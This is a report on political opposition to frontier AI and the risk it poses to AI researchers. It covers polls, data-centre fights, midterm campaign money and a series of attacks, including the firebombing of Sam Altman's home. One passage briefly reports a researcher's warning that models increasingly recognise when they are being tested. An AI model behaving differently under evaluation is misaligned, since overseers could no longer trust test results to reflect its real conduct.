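# Political Mobilisation Against Frontier AI and the Risk to AI Researchers

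## What it means for a movement to target researchers

Political mobilisation against frontier AI turns shared discontent with the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and with the companies that build them, into organised action such as voting, lobbying, protest or sabotage. Its participants include residents who oppose data centres, campaigners who want advanced AI slowed or stopped, candidates for office, and populists on the left and right. A few attacks and a larger number of threats accompanied this opposition in 2025 and 2026, which raises the question of whether such a movement could target the people who do the technical work.

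*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys based on random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In one of them, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A handful of companies build the systems that these people distrust. Many of the companies' employees sign research papers, speak at conferences and keep public profiles, so a stranger can learn their names. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* in the Wall Street Journal (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026).

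### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day, so its boundary moves as the technology improves. Lawmakers need a fixed definition, and California's 2025 statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, sets the boundary by computing power. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

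That threshold already excludes some frontier models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of those models advanced the state of the art. The statute allows for such changes by requiring a state agency to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The looser meaning is better for studying political opposition anyway, because people's anger at an AI company doesn't depend on how many operations it used to train its models.

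In this report, an AI researcher is anyone who designs, trains or studies advanced AI systems at a company, university or institute. Executives decide what a company builds and when to release it, and investors fund the work. Other firms build the data centres, which house the computers that train and run models, and local officials vote on whether to approve each site. Some people hold two of these roles, such as a founder who is also a senior scientist, but the groups differ in how visible they are and in what their opponents blame them for. A resident worried about electricity prices can confront a council member at a public meeting and may never have heard of any AI researcher. Someone who believes that advanced AI could end human life has more reason to think about the people who design it.

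Researchers do not always side with their employers. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned over concern that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). An attacker who treated everyone at these companies as the enemy could easily harm someone who shared his fears.

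### Why AI companies fit the part of an elite

Some scholars regard populism as a strategy by which a leader governs through a direct bond with followers, others as a deliberately rude style of politics, and some economists have used the word for reckless public spending. The most useful definition here comes from the political scientists Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, whose *Populism* describes a "thin-centered ideology" that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. It is thin because it includes few positions of its own on taxes, trade or technology, so populists must combine it with a fuller set of ideas such as socialism or nationalism. That is why people on the left and the right can make much the same complaint against AI companies.

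Populism divides the people from the elite on moral grounds. According to a University of Oslo definition, socialism distinguishes the two sides by economic position, while populism treats only the people as authentic. Wealth and power help populists identify the elite, but their accusation against it is betrayal.

Frontier AI companies fit that charge well. They are few and rich, and some of their leaders have publicly predicted that AI will replace large numbers of workers. They also have support in government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) argues that the order served economic elites at the expense of consumers, and that "populism versus institutionalism" describes the American politics of AI better than humans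 versus machines. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about six in ten US adults are not confident that companies will develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% have little or no confidence that the government can regulate it.

This account fits only in part. About half of US adults use chatbots, by the same survey, so many of the people in this story are also customers. Researchers also belong less clearly to the elite than their employers do. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser write that populists identify the elite first by leading positions in politics, the economy, the media and the arts, and most researchers hold no such position. But populists separate the people from the elite on moral grounds, so they can change who counts as elite to suit themselves. The Austrian Freedom Party used to attack "the media" as a tool of the elite while exempting the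 country's most popular tabloid, which supported it. A campaign against AI could likewise praise a researcher who resigns in protest and treat the colleagues who stay as accomplices. On this account, company heads should face hostility first, and ordinary researchers only if somebody argues that they share the blame.

Much opposition to AI is not populist. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser contrast populism with pluralism, the belief that society consists of many overlapping groups whose interests politics should reconcile. A union that bargains over automation, or a neighbourhood that asks for quieter cooling at a data centre, wants a better deal and can seek one without blaming a corrupt elite. People can also fear that AI will cause human extinction without believing that such an elite exists.

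### From voting to violence, and from pressure to attack

Most opposition is lawful, such as voting, writing to representatives, bringing lawsuits, boycotting products and marching. Civil disobedience breaks the law openly and without violence, as when protesters block the entrance to an office and wait for the police. Sabotage damages property, such as a power line or a building site. Threats are meant to frighten people, whether or not the sender intends to carry them out. Physical attacks are the most extreme form of opposition. Activists use the term "direct action" for anything meant to stop or disrupt an activity without first persuading officials to do so. The term can refer to a peaceful blockade or to arson, so a report of "direct action" against an AI company is of little use without details of what the activists did.

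This is an order of severity, and people do not necessarily move through it in sequence. A person can march for years without breaking a law, or can start with a threat without ever having attended a meeting.

Targeting means singling out named people, and it comes in three kinds that differ in almost every respect that matters for prediction.

| Kind of targeting | What it can involve | Who can carry it out |
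|---|---|---|
| Violence | Assault, arson at a home, bombs | One person |
| Harassment | Threats, publication of home addresses, protests outside homes, floods of abusive messages | One person or a loose crowd |
| Political and legal pressure | Subpoenas, hostile hearings, lawsuits against individuals, campaigns for someone's dismissal | Officials, litigants or an organised group |

Evidence about one kind of targeting may be of little use in judging another. A movement that wins elections shows that it can bring researchers before a committee, but its success is almost no evidence about the risk of bombings, and might even reduce that risk if supporters feel that politics works. Conversely, a single attacker can act for a cause with no popular following. Researchers also need different protection against each kind, since guards and locked doors help against intruders but not subpoenas, and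 a researcher who has never been in physical danger may still leave the field after months of abuse.

Grouping these actions together also does not imply that they are morally equivalent, since a subpoena is an ordinary instrument of democratic government and a firebombing is a crime. Nor does pressure on a company necessarily target its staff. California's statute places its duties on developers and was intended partly to protect whistleblowers, so a law prompted by public anger at AI can leave an individual researcher better protected than before. A ban on a line of research would eliminate jobs without singling anyone out, but a legislature or court that names a researcher is targeting that person.

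### Radicalisation of opinion and of action

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) argues that radical opinion and radical action are separate processes, and pictures each as a pyramid. On this view, the number of people in a survey who are angry about AI, or even excuse violence, is not a count of future attackers.

The opinion pyramid sorts people by what they believe. Those at the base do not care about the cause. Sympathisers, one level up, believe in it but do not justify violence. Justifiers, above them, do justify violence, and the few people at the top feel a personal moral duty to take it up. The action pyramid sorts people by what they do, from base to top: nothing, legal activism, illegal action, and illegal action against civilians, which McCauley and Moskalenko call terrorism. People can skip levels in either pyramid, moving up or down, and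 someone high in one is not necessarily high in the other.

Their evidence comes mainly from research on jihadist terrorism. Polls suggested that at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and in Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. The number who had acted was perhaps in the hundreds. They conclude from gaps of this size that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Other research on extreme behaviour shows a similar pattern. In one study they cite, about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts, but only 5% ever attempted suicide.

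Some people join in violence without holding radical ideas, because a friend or lover is already involved, because they want status or excitement, or because small illegal acts led to larger ones. Others hold radical ideas for a long time before they get an opportunity to act. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had written jihadist posts for months and did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical ideas act on them.

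The 99% figure may not hold for AI. It is a rough ratio between a poll estimate and a guess at the number of militants, for one cause in two countries. Even a tiny fraction of a very large public can be several people. The action pyramid is also coarse in the middle, where it counts both a peaceful sit-in and the burning of an empty building as illegal action, though they pose quite different risks to a researcher.

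The model's proponents concede that lone attackers are its hardest case, since a person who acts without a group may seem to go directly from belief to violence. They describe two types. The first is isolated, aggrieved and often mentally ill, and is motivated as much by loneliness and the wish for escape as by ideas. They place Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who posted bombs to scientists and others, in this group. The second is socially connected and moved by unusually strong sympathy for victims. Their example is Clayton Waagner, an opponent of abortion who twice shut down clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, and who turned to action as he held his stillborn granddaughter. Strong emotion does lead such a person to act on an opinion, and a sincere belief that AI will kill everyone's children could plausibly have a similar effect.

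Public opinion is still relevant even though the two processes are separate. In a later chapter, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more attention to what people believe the wider public thinks, because that belief can encourage or discourage violence. Someone may be more willing to act if they expect applause rather than disgust. Polls on AI can therefore bear on the risk to researchers, but only indirectly, through what potential attackers believe the public thinks.

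There are four main views on where opposition to AI is heading. Some observers expect it to stay within ordinary politics, because voters who can win elections, block data centres and pass laws have little reason to turn to violence. Others think AI itself creates the conditions for attacks on its makers, because it does harm faster than institutions can respond and nobody seems to be held accountable. A third group focuses on the effect of language, but its members disagree about whether critics' warnings or AI companies' own predictions do more to encourage attackers. A fourth group thinks violence becomes more likely when governments and companies treat lawful opponents as a security threat.

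## How opposition to AI became a political cause

Opposition to AI grew out of several largely unrelated causes. Some campaigners feared human extinction, while residents objected to noisy data centres that might raise their electricity bills. Unions and artists wanted to protect their work, and parents worried about what chatbots told their children. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties were campaigning on these grievances.

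### Groups that fear extinction

PauseAI and Stop AI both want to halt the development of frontier AI because they think it could end human life, but they disagree about whether to break the law. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI took its name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had published that March. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest funder.

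PauseAI has local chapters and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology. It uses the methods of an ordinary pressure group. In April 2026 Elmore was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid being associated with extreme views.

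Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to use civil disobedience. They founded Stop AI in 2024 and protested against OpenAI. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The next month Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

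The group then fell out over whether to remain nonviolent. During one dispute, Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence and allegedly assaulted another leader. He then disappeared. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025, and its present leaders say they are committed to nonviolence. Much of this account comes from the two groups, which were answering questions days after the attack on Altman's home and had strong reasons to distance themselves from it. Still, the split between them shows that PauseAI was willing to lose committed activists over tactics well before that attack.

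### Residents against data centres

The largest strand of opposition to AI is local. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to American data centres, counted at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Over two years, $18 billion worth of projects had failed after opposition and another $46 billion had been delayed. The common complaints, which residents might also make about a large factory, were higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space.

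The number of groups then rose from 396 at the end of 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported from the project's research, to 833 in 49 states by the end of March 2026 (Data Center Watch, 2026). Opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $156 billion in the whole of 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), and 75 or more projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Politicians from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban new data centres.

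TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the total fell by nearly half in the second quarter, to 45 projects worth $68 billion. Headlines often describe such sums as "blocked", although they include projects that were only delayed. The fall does not necessarily mean that opposition had weakened. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes states and towns adopting restrictions before any developer has proposed a site, and the total can't include projects that were never announced. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched a statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use.

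Data Center Watch sells its full reports to people who worry about political risk, and its researchers may find more groups partly because they look harder. A project can also stall for reasons other than protest. But the results of local votes do not depend on its counts, and they also show opposition to data centres. On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or condemned construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement.

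Some of the opposition to data centres is anger at AI itself. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the centres, though he warns against dismissing their complaints about electricity and water as irrational. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, people called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the centres as a proxy because they are the most visible part of AI, so people who are unhappy about AI for any reason can fight one at a council meeting. A town can refuse a data centre but has no vote on whether OpenAI trains another model.

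Residents in the Netherlands and Chile were fighting data centres before frontier AI was a political issue. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the council approved a huge data centre for Meta in December 2021. A local party that opposed it came first in the municipal elections three months later, and Meta dropped the plan that summer. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, residents campaigned for years against a Google data centre because of the water it would use. An environmental court partly revoked the project's permit in 2024, and Google agreed to start again with a different cooling system. Opponents in both places used elections or courts to block a technology company's plans, and their case did not depend on what AI might do.

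### Workers, artists, parents and churches

The writers and musicians who campaigned over AI had specific demands and someone to negotiate with. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. In February 2025 more than a thousand British musicians released an album of silent recordings to protest against a government plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission.

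The newer fear is broader, and workers have no obvious party to negotiate with. At the event Mills describes, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that younger union members in Michigan were frightened about the careers they were just beginning. Some worried about spending years and borrowing money to learn skills that AI would make worthless. Persily heard similar anxieties from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. Asked how politicians should respond, Mamo said he did not think anyone yet had a robust set of answers.

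Parents became a political force through lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and other families later sued OpenAI. In September 2025 Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and one of the AI companies' harshest critics. Children's safety gives conservative politicians a reason to regulate technology companies without sharing the left's view of business.

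Religious leaders have mainly lent authority to the cause. Pope Leo XIV told cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI raised new challenges for human dignity and labour. By December, AI safety campaigners hoped he could rally support for regulation, according to the newsletter Transformer.

### The populist cases from left and right

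Critics on the left complain that AI transfers money and power to a few companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that investment in AI is about "hoarding power for the few". It wants campaigners to connect AI with economic populism and to target the industry as an opponent of working people. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned that the largest technology companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy".

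The left was slow to make this its main position. In February 2026, Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had largely convinced itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore, leaving serious discussion of its future to the right. Someone who believes that AI is mostly marketing is unlikely to join a campaign to stop it from taking over the world. But people who hold either view can support the same moratorium, since those who think AI is overhyped also see little reason to build power-hungry data centres for it.

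The right makes the argument in almost the same words. Hawley, whom Brookings quotes alongside Warren, speaks of "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent". Populist conservatives had already acted on this concern. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in Trump's tax bill, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Three months later Bannon signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Other signatories included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advised the Vatican on AI.

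Trump supports building data centres. He said that communities which reject them "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). In September 2026 he complained of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". But his own coalition is divided. A Trump-funded campaign group attacked a Democrat in Colorado for supporting data centres, according to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The group evidently thought that voters opposed them.

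### Warnings from inside the industry

People in the AI industry have given its opponents a lot of material. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that companies had to slow the pace at which they improved their models. Elon Musk and Altman agreed, though Altman added that "pacing" did not mean stopping. Some researchers wanted much more. Dan Selsam, who works on capabilities at OpenAI, warned that pacing would not limit the long-term risk enough, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said the following month that AI progress should stop, and that Anthropic or OpenAI should stop first, on its own.

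Prominent scientists had warned of the danger years earlier. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, signed it, as did Altman and Amodei.

Warnings from insiders make the movement more credible and place responsibility on the people who do the work. Vice President JD Vance told the companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop". Warren made a related accusation in October, when Anthropic was telling the public that AI might cause a catastrophe while preparing to sell shares in what she called the largest stock offering in history. Neither named individual researchers, but anyone who accepts that argument could apply it to an engineer as easily as to a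 company.

### What Americans say, and what they vote on

The surveys that Roser compared had already shown that more Americans dislike AI than like it, and polls from 2026 found that many also think it dangerous. Hashim and his co-authors collected several from September. In one, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17% of both Trump and Kamala Harris voters thought it "almost certain to happen". In another, 60% of the electorate wanted the country to slow AI development to make sure it was safe, even if China got ahead, and 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters believed that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. 80% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause mass unemployment.

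The wording matters in each case. "At least a moderate risk" includes people with only a vague worry, and few respondents would oppose making a technology safe, although the mention of China gave them a reason to. Attitudes to local data centres are easier to interpret. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). More strikingly, Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in areas that passed restrictions on data centres.

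People can dislike AI without basing their vote on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, gathered polls from October in which only a tiny minority named AI as their main concern. After the election, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited an exit poll in which most voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the share at 56%.

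| Poll | What it measured | Share choosing AI or data centres | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Most important issue in deciding a vote, in the voter's own words | Under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Most important problem facing the US | 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| NBC News, October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
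| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% | Mills |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether it was a crucial or major factor | 56% | Gage |

These results are compatible because the questions differ. When people must choose the most important issue, more choose the economy than AI. When asked whether something was a major factor, they can say yes to many things, and those worried about electricity prices have a good reason to include data centres. AI was a real concern for a majority but the deciding one for very few. That is still a large change, since Reason notes that nobody would have called data centres their top issue in 2024.

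A small group of voters who feel strongly about an issue can also have more influence than its size suggests. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign funds that supports AI safety, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and his co-authors compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which have rarely been top issues for most Americans but can still swing elections.

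### Campaign money and the midterms

Much of the money came through super PACs, American campaign funds that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry's side, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single federal law to override state AI regulation.

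Two kinds of groups spent against the pro-industry funds. The Public First network, which Carson leads, wants binding safety rules for frontier companies and supports candidates in both parties. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage calls "AI Populists", try to punish politicians who are close to the industry. AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails. According to Gage, pro-industry funds had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, and the safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million.

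AI fortunes paid for much of the campaign on both sides, so it was not a contest between billionaires and ordinary citizens. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Amodei and some of the company's researchers gave to Public First's super PACs. The industry also tried to look like a grassroots movement. Transformer reported that Build American AI, a group that promotes the technology, boasted of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on advertisements to find them.

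Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage lists. The best known was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline" and defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham. The two populist funds claimed a perfect record because all 11 of their targets lost. Those 11 targets were ten people, since both funds had opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger at data centres had helped shape key races.

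That anger is hard to separate from the wider swing against Republicans. Newsweek calculated that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeat was known the next day had records that favoured AI, but the figure means little without the same calculation for Republicans who kept their seats. Public First's results offer a better comparison, because one network backed candidates from both parties on the same issue. All four Democrats in Gage's account won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If voters had chosen mainly by a candidate's position on AI, the Republicans should have done better, although some may have had harder seats to win. But the national swing does not explain why Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles whom Guardrails opposed, lost his seat in his party's best year in decades.

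The evidence from campaign advertising is also ambiguous. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, so their strategists thought the issue would help. But *Reason* reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres as well, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that opposition had become too common to win votes.

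The best-supported judgement comes from Hashim (2026), who concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) likewise attributes the election result to many factors, but it describes AI as a newly prominent issue and predicts that it will top the new Congress's agenda. Even so, Hashim expects a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027, if Trump can be persuaded to sign it.

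### One movement or several

The opponents share enemies but have no common leadership or programme. Gage sorts American AI politics into six factions, and most of the critics fall into four of them: people who fear catastrophe, people concerned with the ethics of present-day systems, left-wing populists and right-wing populists. They disagree about what the problem is. The left-wing populists in her guide think it is who controls AI, while the safety faction thinks the technology itself could be catastrophic. Public ownership of the companies might satisfy these populists but would do little for the safety faction. Guardrails Alliance also wants to make AI money "politically toxic", which would be awkward for a safety movement that has accepted tens of millions of dollars from Anthropic.

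The Democrats' victory will probably make these differences more visible. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the party will fracture, because many different types of Democrats won and voters will now judge them on results. Mamo, who works for a group that recruits Democratic candidates, already opposes a national ban on data centres, since some regions want the investment. The opposition is better described as a coalition that can unite against a particular data centre or bill than as one movement. A researcher at an AI company faces several groups of critics, and she can infer little about the others from the restraint of one.

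Most of the anger is directed at buildings and companies. Local groups trying to stop construction confront developers and council members. The populists name individuals more often, but they name the rich and powerful. "AI billionaires are buying our elections" is a slogan of Guardrails Alliance, whose founders work at AI companies. The new Congress has similar priorities. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised before the election to summon AI chief executives. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records Democratic leaders' promises to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how frontier companies test and monitor their models. Researchers do that work, so they could be called to explain it, but the inquiry would be into the company.

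Ordinary researchers have so far figured in the politics of AI mostly as people whose warnings its opponents quote. A campaign in Montana ran an advertisement in which Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warned that AI might cause human extinction. PauseAI and Stop AI, the groups that focus most on laboratories and the people in them, have played a much smaller part in elections than the residents who object to data centres, so the size of the opposition is a poor guide to the danger researchers face.

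## Attacks and threats linked to AI since 2025

Violence over AI was still rare in September 2025, when *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (RANE, 2025), a risk consultancy's forecast, described only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on infrastructure such as data centres. Over the following year, attackers set fire to a building site in France, cut off electricity to part of Berlin, shot at a councillor's house in Indianapolis and firebombed Sam Altman's home.

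Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from police statements, press reports and attackers' claims of responsibility, and courts have established very little. The most prominent prosecution, of the man accused of attacking Altman's home, had not reached trial by July 2026.

### Sabotage and a terrorism arrest in Europe

In November 2025 arsonists attacked the construction site of an "Artificial Intelligence Campus" at a data centre in Meudon, France, where the data-centre company Equinix was to house computers for training AI. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) attributes the fire to a cell of insurrectionary anarchists, who work in small secret groups without central leadership, but names no suspect. The attackers' statement accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying it worked with companies developing AI for border control and for weapons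 used in Gaza. They objected to military and police uses of AI rather than to the risk of extinction or unemployment.

The Berlin attack did far more damage. In January 2026 saboteurs burned power cables and left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity. The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), an anarchist network, claimed responsibility and said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's energy-intensive data centres.

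AI's role is hard to judge. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks since 2011 to the Vulkangruppe, on targets such as railways and power lines, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days. The network was sabotaging power lines long before data centres became a popular grievance, so AI may have given it a new justification more than a new motive. A claim of responsibility also doesn't prove who carried out an attack.

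On 7 April 2026 attackers used incendiary devices at a building site in Pisa, where the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, an Italian university, was constructing a technology centre. Near the French city of Bourges, others attacked electrical facilities that supplied arms factories. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and condemned the links between technology, research and war. The Pisa attack is relevant to researchers because they would work in the centre once it was finished. Its connection with AI is loose, because the stated grievance was military research in general.

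Four days earlier, Italian authorities had arrested a 26-year-old resident of Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, on which he allegedly published weapons guides and encouraged attacks on major institutions. Lubrano describes him as an anarcho-primitivist, someone who thinks civilisation is oppressive and wants to return to pre-industrial life. AI was only part of what he opposed. His following is large for an extremist, but people follow accounts for many reasons, so its size is weak evidence of how many wanted violence.

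### The threat that locked down OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because it believed that a man previously associated with Stop AI wanted to hurt its staff. Wired, which obtained the company's internal messages, reported that police had received an emergency call about the man that morning. He had written online a few hours earlier that he no longer belonged to Stop AI.

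No attack followed. The accusation rests on the emergency call and OpenAI's warning to its staff, neither of which establishes what the man intended. Still, this case is closer than most to what researchers fear, because the company thought he was interested in its employees and not just its chief executive.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

Early on 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "no data centers". Gibson had recently supported a data centre in a residential neighbourhood. The shots woke him, according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). Neither he nor his son was hurt.

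The note makes the motive clearer than in most of these cases, but the attacker's identity is less clear. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) attributes the shooting to one man, while *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, an AFP report in Dawn (2026), refers to "those behind" it. Neither names a suspect. Gibson was an elected official with one vote on a local project and had no part in building AI.

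### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

The attack on Altman's home came four days later, on 10 April. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the house, set an exterior gate alight and ran away. Less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors say he told security guards that he wanted to kill everyone inside (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

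OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reported that nobody at the house or the offices was hurt. When prosecutors announced the charges, officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

The alleged motive was fear of AI. A federal criminal complaint quotes Moreno-Gama's writing about "our impending extinction". Police say he carried a document that listed names and addresses and called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. No published description of the list mentions researchers. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that months earlier he had talked in a podcast interview about "Luigi'ing" technology executives. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024.

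California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home*. Federal prosecutors separately charged him with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which in law includes firebombs. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

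His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial. Ward said that the defendant was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

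Both accounts of his motive can be true. Someone with psychosis can also hold political beliefs, and delusions often draw on ideas already in circulation. The illness would matter more in court, where prosecutors must prove that he intended to kill. It also makes the case weaker evidence about what ordinary members of the movement might do.

Moreno-Gama had some contact with organised opponents of AI. The Soufan Center, a security research group, says that he had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and posted regularly in its online chat forum on Discord. He also asked on Stop AI's server whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI cofounder, told AFP that moderators warned him he would be banned for it and that he never came back. Her account favours her own group, but it suggests that he sought approval for violence there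 and did not get it.

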